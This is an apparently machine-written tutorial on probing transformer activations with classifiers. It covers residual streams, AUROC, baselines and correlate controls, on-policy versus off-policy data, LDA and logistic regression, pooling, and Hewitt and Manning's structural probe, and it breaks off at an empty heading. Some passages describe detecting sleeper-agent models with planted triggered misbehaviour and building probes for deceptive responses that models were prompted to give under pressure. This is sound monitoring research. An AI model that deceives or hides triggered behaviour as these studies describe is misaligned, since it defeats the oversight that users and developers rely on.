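# Linking a transformer's internal activations to labels, task annotations and prediction outcomes

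## What it means to link an activation to a label

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns text into numbers, performs many calculations on them, and ends with a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The numbers in between are its activations, and nothing marks which of them relate to verbs or to lying. Probing is one of the most common ways to link activations to labels. A researcher collects activations for many texts with known labels (noun or verb, praise or complaint, true or false), trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activation, and then tests the classifier on texts that weren't used in training. If the predictions are accurate, there is some kind of link between the activations and the labels, and most of the arguments about probing are about what kind of link it is.

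### From a sentence to activations

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia." into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get a token each, while rarer ones are split into several. For example, a common type of tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Suppose the Canberra sentence becomes seven tokens, the six words and the full stop.

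The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and passes the seven vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector and leave what was already there in the sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the calculation at layer ℓ as

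hₗ′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = hₗ′ + MLPₗ(hₗ′)

leaving out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity. The running vector h is the residual stream. After any given layer it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the attention and MLP parts have added so far. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer, and in most of the work on probing it is the residual stream at that point. A model with 30 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers produces 210 activations for the seven tokens, or 840,000 numbers for one short sentence.

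Because of attention, the same word gets different activations in different sentences. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. In models that predict the next token, attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at "Canberra" therefore cannot reflect the rest of the sentence, so anyone who wants to read off whether the sentence is true has to use an activation near its end, such as the one at the full stop, which can reflect the whole sentence. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by converting the final token's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

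### Fitting a probe and scoring it

A probe is a function g that takes an activation h and predicts a label y. The researcher fits it on pairs (h, y) and keeps the model frozen so that the activations don't change. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies four parts of this setup: the model, its training data, the probe, and the probe's labelled data. The score depends on all four, so a high or low score may not tell us much about the model. The usual choice is a linear probe, which scores each class by a weighted sum of h's coordinates, so each class corresponds to one direction.

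A linear probe's score on the examples used to fit it is uninformative. With vectors of 4,000 numbers and only 1,000 labelled statements, some set of weights will nearly always sort the statements perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore fit the weights on a training set and report the score on a separate test set. Many also keep a validation set for decisions such as which layer to use or when to stop training.

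Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe gets right. It is easy to understand but can be misleading. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that has learned nothing can reach 90% accuracy by always predicting "correct".

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem by measuring ranking. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false statements 0.5 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and anything below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones. The probe that always predicts "correct" drops to 0.5.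 However, AUROC ignores where the cut-off lies. A probe that gives every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.3 has an AUROC of 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 would classify every statement as false.

### Where the method came from

Linking activations to labels began in neuroscience. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the idea to studies from 2003, 2005 and 2008 that trained classifiers on recordings of brain activity to work out what a person was seeing or reading. Several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016.

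The best-known of these early papers, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), fitted linear probes at many depths of an image-recognition network to predict the category of the image. It compared the probes to thermometers placed at different points in the network, which take readings without affecting it. On ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, the probe's error was 0.99 on the raw input, close to guessing. The error fell at almost every block and reached 0.31 at the last one.

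The category becomes easier for a linear classifier to pick out in deeper layers, but the network does not gain information about it along the way. Alain and Bengio explain that each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so by the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the image than the one before. They also put probes on a small digit-recognition network before any training, and its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A good probe score therefore does not show that the network has learned anything, and this observation has shaped most of the later work on controls.

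Belinkov dates the first studies of this kind in language research to 2015, when researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Later studies examined translation systems and sentence encoders, and then transformers.

### Three places a label can come from

The word "label" covers three rather different things, and the difference matters for what a good score would mean.

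Some labels are annotations of the input, such as "proper noun" for "Canberra" or "complaint" for "the food was cold". A person or a rule can assign such a label from the text alone. The rule can be as simple as marking a review as containing negation if it includes a word from a fixed list ("not", "never", "no"). Belinkov notes that studies relying on annotations end up probing for whatever existing datasets cover, often only in English.

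Other labels depend on facts about the world. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but the sentences have the same grammar and tone, so the text alone does not determine the label. If a probe can distinguish such sentences, either the activations carry information from the model's training or some other pattern in the dataset reveals the answer. Ivanova and colleagues mention an early attempt to recover the physical size of objects from networks trained only on language.

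The third source is the model's own behaviour. A researcher asks the model "What is the capital of Australia?", stores the activation at the end of the question, lets the model answer, and marks the answer as right or wrong. This label depends on both the question and the model, because another model will get different questions wrong. The labels also need redoing whenever someone retrains the model or changes how it generates text. Refusal labels, which record whether the model turned down a request, are of the same kind.

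Ivanova and colleagues define a probe's target features as independent of the system under study. This definition fits annotations and facts about the world but not outcomes, because the model computes its reply from its activations. At the last layer, the activation at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first token of the reply. If refusals nearly always open with the same few words, we learn almost nothing from a probe that predicts refusal from that layer. Predicting refusal from a layer halfway up is more interesting. Predicting whether an answer will be right is harder still, because correctness depends on the world as well as on what the model is about to write.

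### Five claims, from weak to strong

Suppose that a probe at layer 15 separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. People have drawn at least five conclusions from results like this:

1. Truth is decodable at layer 15, meaning that some probe can predict it there.
2. The representation does the work, and the probe has not simply learned the task by itself.
3. The probe reads truth, and not some other property that goes along with truth in this dataset.
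4. The model uses what the probe reads when it produces its output.
5. The link holds on new data, of a kind that the probe was not fitted on.

Only the first claim follows from the score, and it requires just a held-out test set and a sensible baseline. It is also a weak claim. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) shows formally that the vectors a language model computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. A strong enough probe could therefore recover nearly anything from nearly any layer. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because one can in principle work out from the retina's signals which object a person is looking at, but that doesn't mean the retina recognises objects. A low score is also inconclusive, as Barez and colleagues note, because the property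 may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it.

A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline to tell how much of it is due to the representation. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on how well the same probe does on something that should be uninformative, such as the activations of an untrained copy of the model, or the real activations with random labels. If it does nearly as well there, most of the 87.8 is due to the probe rather than the representation.

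No accuracy figure can show that a probe detects the intended label rather than a correlate. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) proves this by comparing two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, where T is the target label, N is some other property, both are either 0 or 1, and 0 < α < 1. Under s₂, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative example scores at most α. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives, which gives each an AUROC of 1. But s₂ also changes when N changes and T does not.

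Klein then shows that real probes behave like s₂. One experiment used restaurant reviews with separate labels for service and food, which agreed 90% of the time in the training data. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for service reached an AUROC of 0.966, and nine probes counted as statistically equivalent to the best. Edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved these probes' "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. When food and service varied independently in the training data, the shift for the best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. The experiment is small (210 edits, 41% of which were accepted by two language models acting as judges), though results in three further settings mostly agree. Testing whether a probe tracks its label rather than a correlate requires holding the label fixed, changing the suspected correlate, and checking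 whether the score moves, as this experiment did.

Testing the fourth claim requires intervening on the model as well as observing it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Activations at one layer may predict refusal without affecting it, because a different concept at an earlier layer may influence both. To find out, a researcher removes or replaces the information inside the model and checks whether the output changes as predicted. A model can contain information it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports that probes could decode a property that had been inserted at random into half of the inputs of a synthetic dataset, even though it didn't help with the task. Some philosophers would not call this representation. Harding's (2023) criteria, discussed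 in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require that the system use the information to perform the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, even a successful intervention shows only that a change at this layer alters refusal under the tested conditions, not that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal.

The fifth claim is the one practical applications depend on, and an ordinary test set does not check it. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and share their topics, phrasing and accidental correlations. The right test is to run the finished probe, unchanged, on data from a different source.

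A link between an activation and a label can hold on new data even if the model does not use that activation, so the five claims do not quite form a sequence in which each depends on the one before. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted bad behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. They fitted it on simple pairs of prompts, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by yes or no, with no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. An alarm needs little more than that, and building it required no evidence that the model uses the direction the detector measures. MacDiarmid and colleagues' own explanation is that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated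 them, so it remains unclear whether the detector measured anything related to danger.

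## Choosing labels, collecting activations and fitting a probe

A probe learns whatever separates its positive examples from its negative ones, even if the researcher didn't intend it. Before fitting the probe, the researcher defines what counts as a positive example, collects text to match, and chooses which of the model's activations to keep. These choices determine what the probe's score means.

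### Defining the label

The label "true" is hard to apply to statements such as "Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" or "Sydney is a pleasant city". A good definition decides such cases, if only by excluding them. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) limit truth to the truth or falsehood of factual statements, which they distinguish from answering questions correctly and from following instructions. They fit their truth probes only on simple, uncontroversial statements that the models very likely understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." They use messier statements from earlier datasets, some of them ambiguous or malformed, only for testing.

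Labels based on a model's behaviour need the same care. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested three models on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a collection of short factual questions about famous and obscure subjects, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. Each model answered each question six times, and a question counted as "unknown" if none of the six answers was correct. The models declined to answer most of the questions, and these abstentions made up 82% of the "unknown" class for Llama, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma. The labels therefore mainly separated questions that a model would decline from questions that it would get right. Detecting confident mistakes would require labelling wrong answers separately from abstentions. The labelling rule also had to cover unusable answers, which made up about 3% of Qwen's main answers and occurred,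 for instance, when the model was still reasoning at the length limit.

Many researchers now use a second language model to assign labels. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) does this for deceptive responses, and discards refusals, unfinished responses and anything the judge model labels as ambiguous. This makes the training labels cleaner, but a deployed probe will still be applied to ambiguous cases. Researchers can also split a vague label into narrower ones. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by models that use tools, replaces "deceptive" with falsification, concealment and equivocation, and fits a separate probe for each.

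### Correlates and splits

Deceptive answers were shorter on average in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, and a probe fitted on such data can get part of its score by detecting length. The simplest remedy is to choose negatives that match the positives on the unwanted property. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which studies a model of DNA rather than text, matches them on sequence length, the proportion of the letters G and C, and the source genome. The exceptions are its probes for resistance to particular drugs, whose training negatives are sequences that confer resistance to other drugs. The study still tests those probes against the matched negatives to check that they respond to the right features.

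Topic and vocabulary are harder to match, but it is easy to measure how well they predict the label. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains a classifier on word statistics alone, weighting rare words more heavily than common ones, and finds that its activation probe does far better. If the word classifier had come close, the labels would have been mostly predictable from vocabulary. This check detects only cues in individual words, so it can't rule out that the probe relies on tone or sentence structure.

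Sometimes a label correlates with another property in the dataset itself. Among statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", the true ones are also more probable as text. Marks and Tegmark add the negation of every statement. The correlation is reversed among the negations, so a probe fitted on the mixture cannot succeed by measuring probability. Klein's restaurant reviews show how much this kind of balancing can achieve, and that the correlated property can still have some influence afterwards.

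The split between training and test data matters just as much. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has 5,882 reference answers to 817 questions, about seven per question, and several true answers to the same question may be near-paraphrases. A random split of the answers would leave most test answers with a closely related answer in the training set, so the probe could score well by recognising the question. Sadeghi and Becker instead split by question, using 408 questions for fitting and 409 for evaluation. They also resample whole questions to compute error bars, because seven answers to one question carry less information than seven unrelated answers.

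The same principle applies to prompts, templates and paraphrases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with no prompts shared between the training, validation and test sets. Removing exact copies is not enough when a language model has written some of the data. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) automatically rejected synthetic spam emails that duplicated an existing one, but still found some highly similar emails when they read the rest. A synthetic example should stay on the same side of the split as the real example it came from.

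### On-policy and off-policy text

A researcher can compute activations for any text, whoever wrote it, by running it through the frozen model. Text is on-policy if the studied model wrote it and off-policy if a person or another model did. Tyagi and Heimersheim use one off-policy task, with spam emails from the public Enron-Spam collection, and one on-policy task, with dishonest responses that Llama-3.3-70B gave under pressure.

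Off-policy text is easy to obtain and can supply examples of behaviour that the model hardly ever shows, but a model's activations may differ between reading a lie and telling one. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that chat-style models, which are trained further after learning to predict text, make much more concentrated next-token predictions when continuing their own text. The entropy of these predictions, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, is 3 to 4 times lower than on text from elsewhere. The paper traces part of the effect to an internal representation of how surprising the input is. This evidence concerns predictions, not probes, but it suggests that activations depend partly on whether the model wrote the text. If the positives are off-policy and the negatives on-policy, a probe may learn to detect who wrote the text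 instead of the intended behaviour.

*AgentDecept* partly guards against this. Its real transcripts contained few cases of concealment or equivocation, so the researchers wrote 12 task scenarios, each with an instruction, a source of pressure and a checkable truth. Gemini 3.8 Flash then wrote paired deceptive and honest dialogues for them, and the researchers replayed the real and synthetic dialogues through the model under study, GLM-4.7-Flash. The pairing puts Gemini's style into both classes. However, if most of the real transcripts are negative for a given label, synthetic text still makes up a larger share of the positives than of the negatives, and the probe could rely on that difference.

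The alternative is to get the model to produce the behaviour itself. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* adds an instruction to the system message, drawn at random from four categories. One category tells the model that it is testing whether the user can spot deceptive responses. The judge assesses each response against the original prompt, without the added instruction. Between 27% and 29% of the deceptive responses came from prompts with no such instruction. If the researcher keeps the instruction in the prompt when collecting activations, the probe can learn to detect the instruction. Removing it means the response is no longer quite on-policy, because the model wrote it for a different prompt.

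### Keeping only items the model knows

Suppose a model states that the Eiffel Tower was finished in 1905. It may be lying, or it may have the date wrong. A dataset that labels both cases "dishonest" will produce a probe that detects false statements rather than lies. To separate the two cases, the honesty benchmark MASK presents the question several times in neutral wording and then again under pressure, for example from a user who says their boss insists on 1905. Tyagi and Heimersheim keep only the questions the model answered correctly in neutral wording, and fit their probes on activations from the final, pressured response.

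They filter the spam dataset in a similar way, by asking the model whether each email is spam. They keep an email labelled as spam if "Yes" scores higher than "No", and a legitimate email if "No" scores higher. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that this rule is lenient, since it keeps emails for which the two scores are nearly equal. Requiring a minimum gap between the scores would give a cleaner set.

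After this filter, the label matches the model's own answer on every remaining email. A study of dishonesty needs this agreement because dishonesty is a departure from what the model believes. It is a limitation for a practical spam detector, because the filter has removed the emails the model gets wrong and the resulting score will overstate performance on an ordinary inbox.

Whether a model counts as knowing an answer also depends on how many times one asks. If it answers correctly with probability p on each attempt, it misses five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵. Sadeghi and Becker calculate this as 0.77 for p = 0.05 and 0.44 for p = 0.15, so five samples will often make a question look unknown when the model could sometimes answer it. A single correct answer can also make a question look known when the model only guessed, especially if there are only two possible answers.

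### How many examples

Some labels are naturally rare. A developer who wants to detect deliberate misbehaviour may have thousands of normal transcripts and only three bad ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulate this by fitting probes with 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). Using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on Enron-Spam and 0.055 on MASK, averaged over the five best probe designs. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which is the share of positives a probe detects when its cut-off flags only 1% of negatives, rose by 0.093 for spam and 0.034 for honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains were only 0.000 and 0.007.

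Discarding negatives to balance the classes is a poor idea when positives are scarce. Logistic regression can instead weight the examples so that each class contributes equally to the loss, as Tyagi and Heimersheim do.

Their results on new data are less encouraging. When they applied the Enron probes to spam text messages, the extra negatives changed AUROC by +0.012 and recall by −0.031 in the 1-to-10 range. Spam is also an easy concept for current models, and it is common enough that they could score every probe on a large balanced test set. Someone with three real examples of misbehaviour could fit a probe the same way but would have almost nothing to test it on.

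Synthetic positives help a little. For the spam task, Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o-mini write new emails modelled on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way worked best for the five strongest probe designs, adding 0.026 AUROC on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Across all 13 designs, tripling worked best. Using 10 or 20 times the original number made performance worse, particularly when there were very few real emails to start from, probably because the probes began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style. Probes that score an email by its similarity to the average positive and average negative example got much worse, perhaps because repetitive synthetic emails shift the average, while probes on sparse autoencoder features kept improving.

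The number of examples needed to compare two probes depends mostly on how much their accuracy differs. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a question of statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference, with a target of at least 0.8. It uses McNemar's test, which is based only on the examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. If probe A alone is right on 40 test examples and probe B alone on 20, the statistic is (40 − 20)²/(40 + 20) ≈ 6.7. This exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

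Zhu and colleagues compared BERT, an early transformer, with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. The task was to tell whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. The accuracies differed by roughly 0.13, and 256 test examples were enough to detect the difference. They also compared BERT with GloVe, an older system of fixed word vectors, at predicting a sentence's tense. BERT's advantage was only about 0.03, and detecting it took more than 1,024 test examples, though 4,096 were enough.

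To plan the size of a dataset in advance, Zhu and colleagues suggest running a small pilot, measuring the gap between the two probes, and choosing the number of training examples n so that

√(2 ln(2|F| / δ) / n) ≤ half the gap,

where |F| is the number of different probes that the weights can express and δ is a small failure probability. The formula comes from learning theory, but there is a mistake in how they apply it. A probe on D-dimensional activations has D + 1 weights, and if each can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)^(D+1) possible probes. They count only 2³² × (D + 1). For D = 4,096, n = 65,536 and δ = 10⁻⁸, their count gives a bound of 0.039. The correct count gives about 1.67, which says nothing about accuracies that lie between 0 and 1.

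The recommended sizes are therefore not guarantees, although they were conservative in the experiments. For the damaged copy of BERT, the formula recommended between 17,000 and 50,000 training examples when about 1,000 were enough. The useful part of the method is running the pilot and then checking whether the difference persists across repeated resamples of the test set.

### Choosing the layer and the token

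Even a short sentence yields hundreds of activations, and most studies keep only a few. Researchers often start with layers near the middle of the model. Sadeghi and Becker tried ten depths in each of their three models. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe's AUROC was 0.886 at layer 4 of 32, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.937 at layer 28. From three-eighths of the depth upward, the choice of layer changed AUROC by at most 0.04 for any combination of model and label. Researchers who search over layers should choose one using validation data, because the highest of many test scores is partly luck.

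Marks and Tegmark use the activation at the full stop to probe whether a whole statement is true. When they tried the last word instead, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so all statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. The natural position for predicting what a model will do is the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated any of its answer. Sadeghi and Becker use this position for their "unknown" label.

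Other labels could be anywhere in the text, and then the researcher needs a way to turn many token scores into one. This is pooling. With w for the probe's weights and h₁, …, hₙ for the activations of n tokens, the simplest versions are

last token: s = wᵀhₙ

mean: s = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵀhⱼ

maximum: s = maxⱼ wᵀhⱼ

Here wᵀh is the weighted sum of h's coordinates. If one token in a 100-token message scores 10 and the other 99 score 0, the mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. The maximum is therefore better at finding a brief signal in a long text. It is also more sensitive to noise, because a longer text has more chances to produce one high score by accident, so the maximum can again correlate with length.

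Sadeghi and Becker compared using the last token's score, the average and the maximum on truthfulness and sentiment in all three models. The maximum did worse than the last token in all six cases, by 0.043 to 0.101 AUROC. Averaging lowered AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016 and raised it for sentiment by 0.006 to 0.015, although the gains for sentiment were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Averaging may not lower the score for sentiment because sentiment is spread over a whole review. The maximum may have done worse partly because they estimated w from last-token activations and then applied it to every token, where the two classes may differ along other directions. *AgentDecept* also uses the maximum token score, but fits its probes on activations from throughout the assistant's text.

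Fitting a probe on individual tokens requires deciding which tokens carry the label. The DNA study marks only the tokens inside a labelled gene as positive when it fits its linear probes. Most text datasets have one label per document, and copying a "deceptive" label to every token also labels words like "the" and "of" as deceptive. One solution is to mark only the relevant spans. The other is to use an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight.

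### Linear probes

Logistic regression is the standard choice. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

p(h) = σ(wᵀh + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ ln p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − p(hᵢ))] + c‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. The first part penalises confident mistakes. The second, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, the weights would grow without limit whenever some direction separates the training data perfectly, as usually happens when activations have more coordinates than there are examples. It is also common to standardise the coordinates first, as *AgentDecept* does, by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty would bear unequally on coordinates that happen to have different scales.

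Difference of means needs no optimisation. If μ₁ is the average activation of the positives and μ₀ that of the negatives, then

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

This ignores how much activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for that variation:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples with the same label and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse is a form of whitening: directions in which the examples of one class are widely scattered get less weight. If the scatter is the same in every direction, the correction changes nothing, and LDA gives the difference-of-means direction, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes.

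To see what the correction does, suppose that both classes are normally distributed in two dimensions, with means that differ by (1, 1) and a covariance of diag(1, 4) in each class. The means are equally far apart in both coordinates, but the second coordinate is twice as noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 rather than 1.

Difference of means gives w = (1, 1). The average scores of the two classes differ by 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance of the score within a class is 1 + 4 = 5. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation, d′ = 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. The AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. The difference between their scores is normal with mean 2 and variance 5 + 5 = 10, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√10) = Φ(0.632) ≈ 0.74, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In general, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

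LDA divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance and gives w = (1, ¼). The gap shrinks to 1.25, but the variance shrinks more, to 1 + 4/16 = 1.25. The separation is then 1.25/√1.25 ≈ 1.118 and the AUROC is Φ(0.791) ≈ 0.79. No other way of scoring these two classes gives a higher AUROC. A probe that ignores the noisy coordinate would reach 0.76, which is better than difference of means.

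LDA's advantage depends on the scatter staying the same. Suppose that the probes are applied to new data in which the class means still differ by (1, 1), but the first coordinate is now the noisy one:

| Probe direction | AUROC, covariance diag(1, 4) | AUROC, covariance diag(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 1) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| First coordinate only, (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| LDA, (1, ¼) | 0.79 | 0.67 |

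Marks and Tegmark accordingly recommend the correction only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

There is also a practical obstacle. A covariance matrix for 4,000 coordinates has about 8 million distinct entries, and with fewer examples than coordinates it has no inverse. The usual solution is to add a constant λ to every diagonal entry before inverting:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

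A very large λ gives nearly the same probe as difference of means, and a small one applies the correction almost in full. Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of λ and plain difference of means. The best probes used a λ close to the average variance per coordinate and reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98 for truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for difference of means on the same data.

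Marks and Tegmark, however, found difference of means about as accurate as logistic regression, even when they tested on other datasets. The most likely explanation is that they built their statements from fixed templates so that little apart from truth would vary, whereas reviews and misconceptions vary in many ways unrelated to the label. They also argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction. When a line can separate the data, logistic regression moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. If some other feature partly overlaps with truth inside the model, that boundary tilts away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. The tilt helps to classify more data of the same kind, but it is a drawback for finding the direction along which the model represents truth, or for changing the model's behaviour by moving activations along that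 direction.

Regularised logistic regression or regularised LDA is the sensible default for prediction on data similar to the training data. Difference of means is worth fitting too, because it takes almost no computation and may hold up better when the new data have different scatter.

### Attention probes and multilayer probes

An attention probe learns two vectors, one that scores tokens and one that decides how much each token counts:

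s = Σⱼ αⱼ vᵀhⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(qᵀhⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qᵀhₖ).

The weights αⱼ are positive and sum to 1. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the result is mean pooling. If q gives one token nearly all the weight, the score is close to that token's own. The probe needs only one label per text, so it suits documents where the relevant passage could be anywhere. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) reports that switching from linear to attention probes raised accuracy at detecting truth from about 78% to 84%. Kramár and colleagues use several pairs of q and v and add the results, though they found this design raises too many false alarms on very long inputs.

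The extra flexibility also lets attention probes exploit more shortcuts. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses them to predict a model's final answer from partway through its reasoning, and trains them on randomly truncated texts so that they cannot rely on length. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's experiments, attention probes had a lower AUROC than other designs when negatives vastly outnumbered positives, although they often had high recall when the classes were balanced.

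A multilayer probe puts a small neural network in place of the weighted sum. With one hidden layer it computes

s = aᵀ ReLU(Wh),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W and a are learned. Such a probe can find labels that no single direction captures. If a label applies when exactly one of two features is present, for example, no weighted sum of those features can separate the classes, but a hidden layer with two units can. Kramár and colleagues apply the network to each token and average the outputs.

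Adding a hidden layer often improves a probe only slightly, and it adds many parameters. On BERT's 768-dimensional activations, a logistic regression has 769 parameters, while Zhu and colleagues' network with 20 hidden units has 15,401. Even with more than 16,000 test examples, they could not distinguish the two probes' performance at spotting swapped words, though they could on some other tasks. Multilayer probes also depend more on their random initialisation. Kramár and colleagues take advantage of this by training many copies and keeping the ones that do best on validation data. Researchers should therefore repeat a run with different seeds before crediting a small improvement to the hidden layer.

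## Reading syntax and sentiment from activations

Syntax was an obvious thing to probe for because linguists had annotated tens of thousands of English sentences with their grammatical structure long before transformers existed. The usual annotation is a dependency tree, which links every word except the root to the word it depends on, called its head. In "The old cat slept", "The" and "old" depend on "cat", and "cat" depends on "slept", the root. An ordinary classifier can predict a label for a single word, such as its part of speech, but a tree is harder to predict because it belongs to the whole sentence, and different sentences have different trees.

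### A parse tree as a table of distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, got around this by describing a tree through distances. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them:

| | The | old | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **old** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **cat** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
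| **slept** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

"The" and "old" are next to each other in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree. The structural probe is a matrix B that turns each word's activation h into a new vector Bh. Its predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference,

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²,

and training adjusts B to make these predictions match the table. For a sentence of n words, the loss is

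(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |true distance − d(i, j)|,

summed over all the training sentences. The same B has to work for every sentence.

A perfect B for this sentence could send "cat" to (0, 0, 0), "The" to (1, 0, 0), "old" to (0, 1, 0) and "slept" to (0, 0, 1). The squared distance from "cat" to each other word is then 1, and between any two of the others it is 1 + 1 = 2, as in the table. Unsquared distances could not match the table, because "The" and "old" would have to lie on opposite sides of "cat", and so would "The" and "slept", which would put "old" and "slept" in the same place. Hewitt and Manning chose squared distances because they consistently worked better in practice.

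A real probe's distances are only approximate. Suppose it predicts 0.9 for old–cat, 1.2 for The–cat, 1.4 for The–old, 1.5 for cat–slept, 2.1 for old–slept and 2.6 for The–slept. The absolute errors add up to 2.1, and the loss counts each pair twice, so it is 4.2/16 ≈ 0.26. To recover a tree, the researcher adds the shortest links first and skips any link that would close a loop. Here, the researcher adds old–cat and The–cat, skips The–old, and then adds cat–slept. All three edges are correct even though the distances were off. The share of true edges recovered this way is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS). Linking each word to the next would recover two of the three edges here.

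Hewitt and Manning fitted their probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection, and tested BERT and an older recurrent network called ELMo:

| Representation | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 |
| The same, averaged over the sentence with nearby words counting most | 51.7 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 |
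| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison because it mixes information between words but has not been trained on language. BERT-large scores almost 23 points higher, so most of that gap must come from training. A separate probe, which matches the squared length of Bh to a word's depth in the tree, found the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time in layer 16 of BERT-large, against 64.4% for the untrained layer.

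Giving B more than 64 or 128 rows did not improve the trees, although BERT-large's activations have 1,024 coordinates. The tree therefore takes up a fairly small part of the space. Hewitt and Manning concede that a deep network would almost certainly parse better than their probe, but they wanted to test only whether a single linear map gives the tree distance between every pair of words.

### Where the structural probe fails

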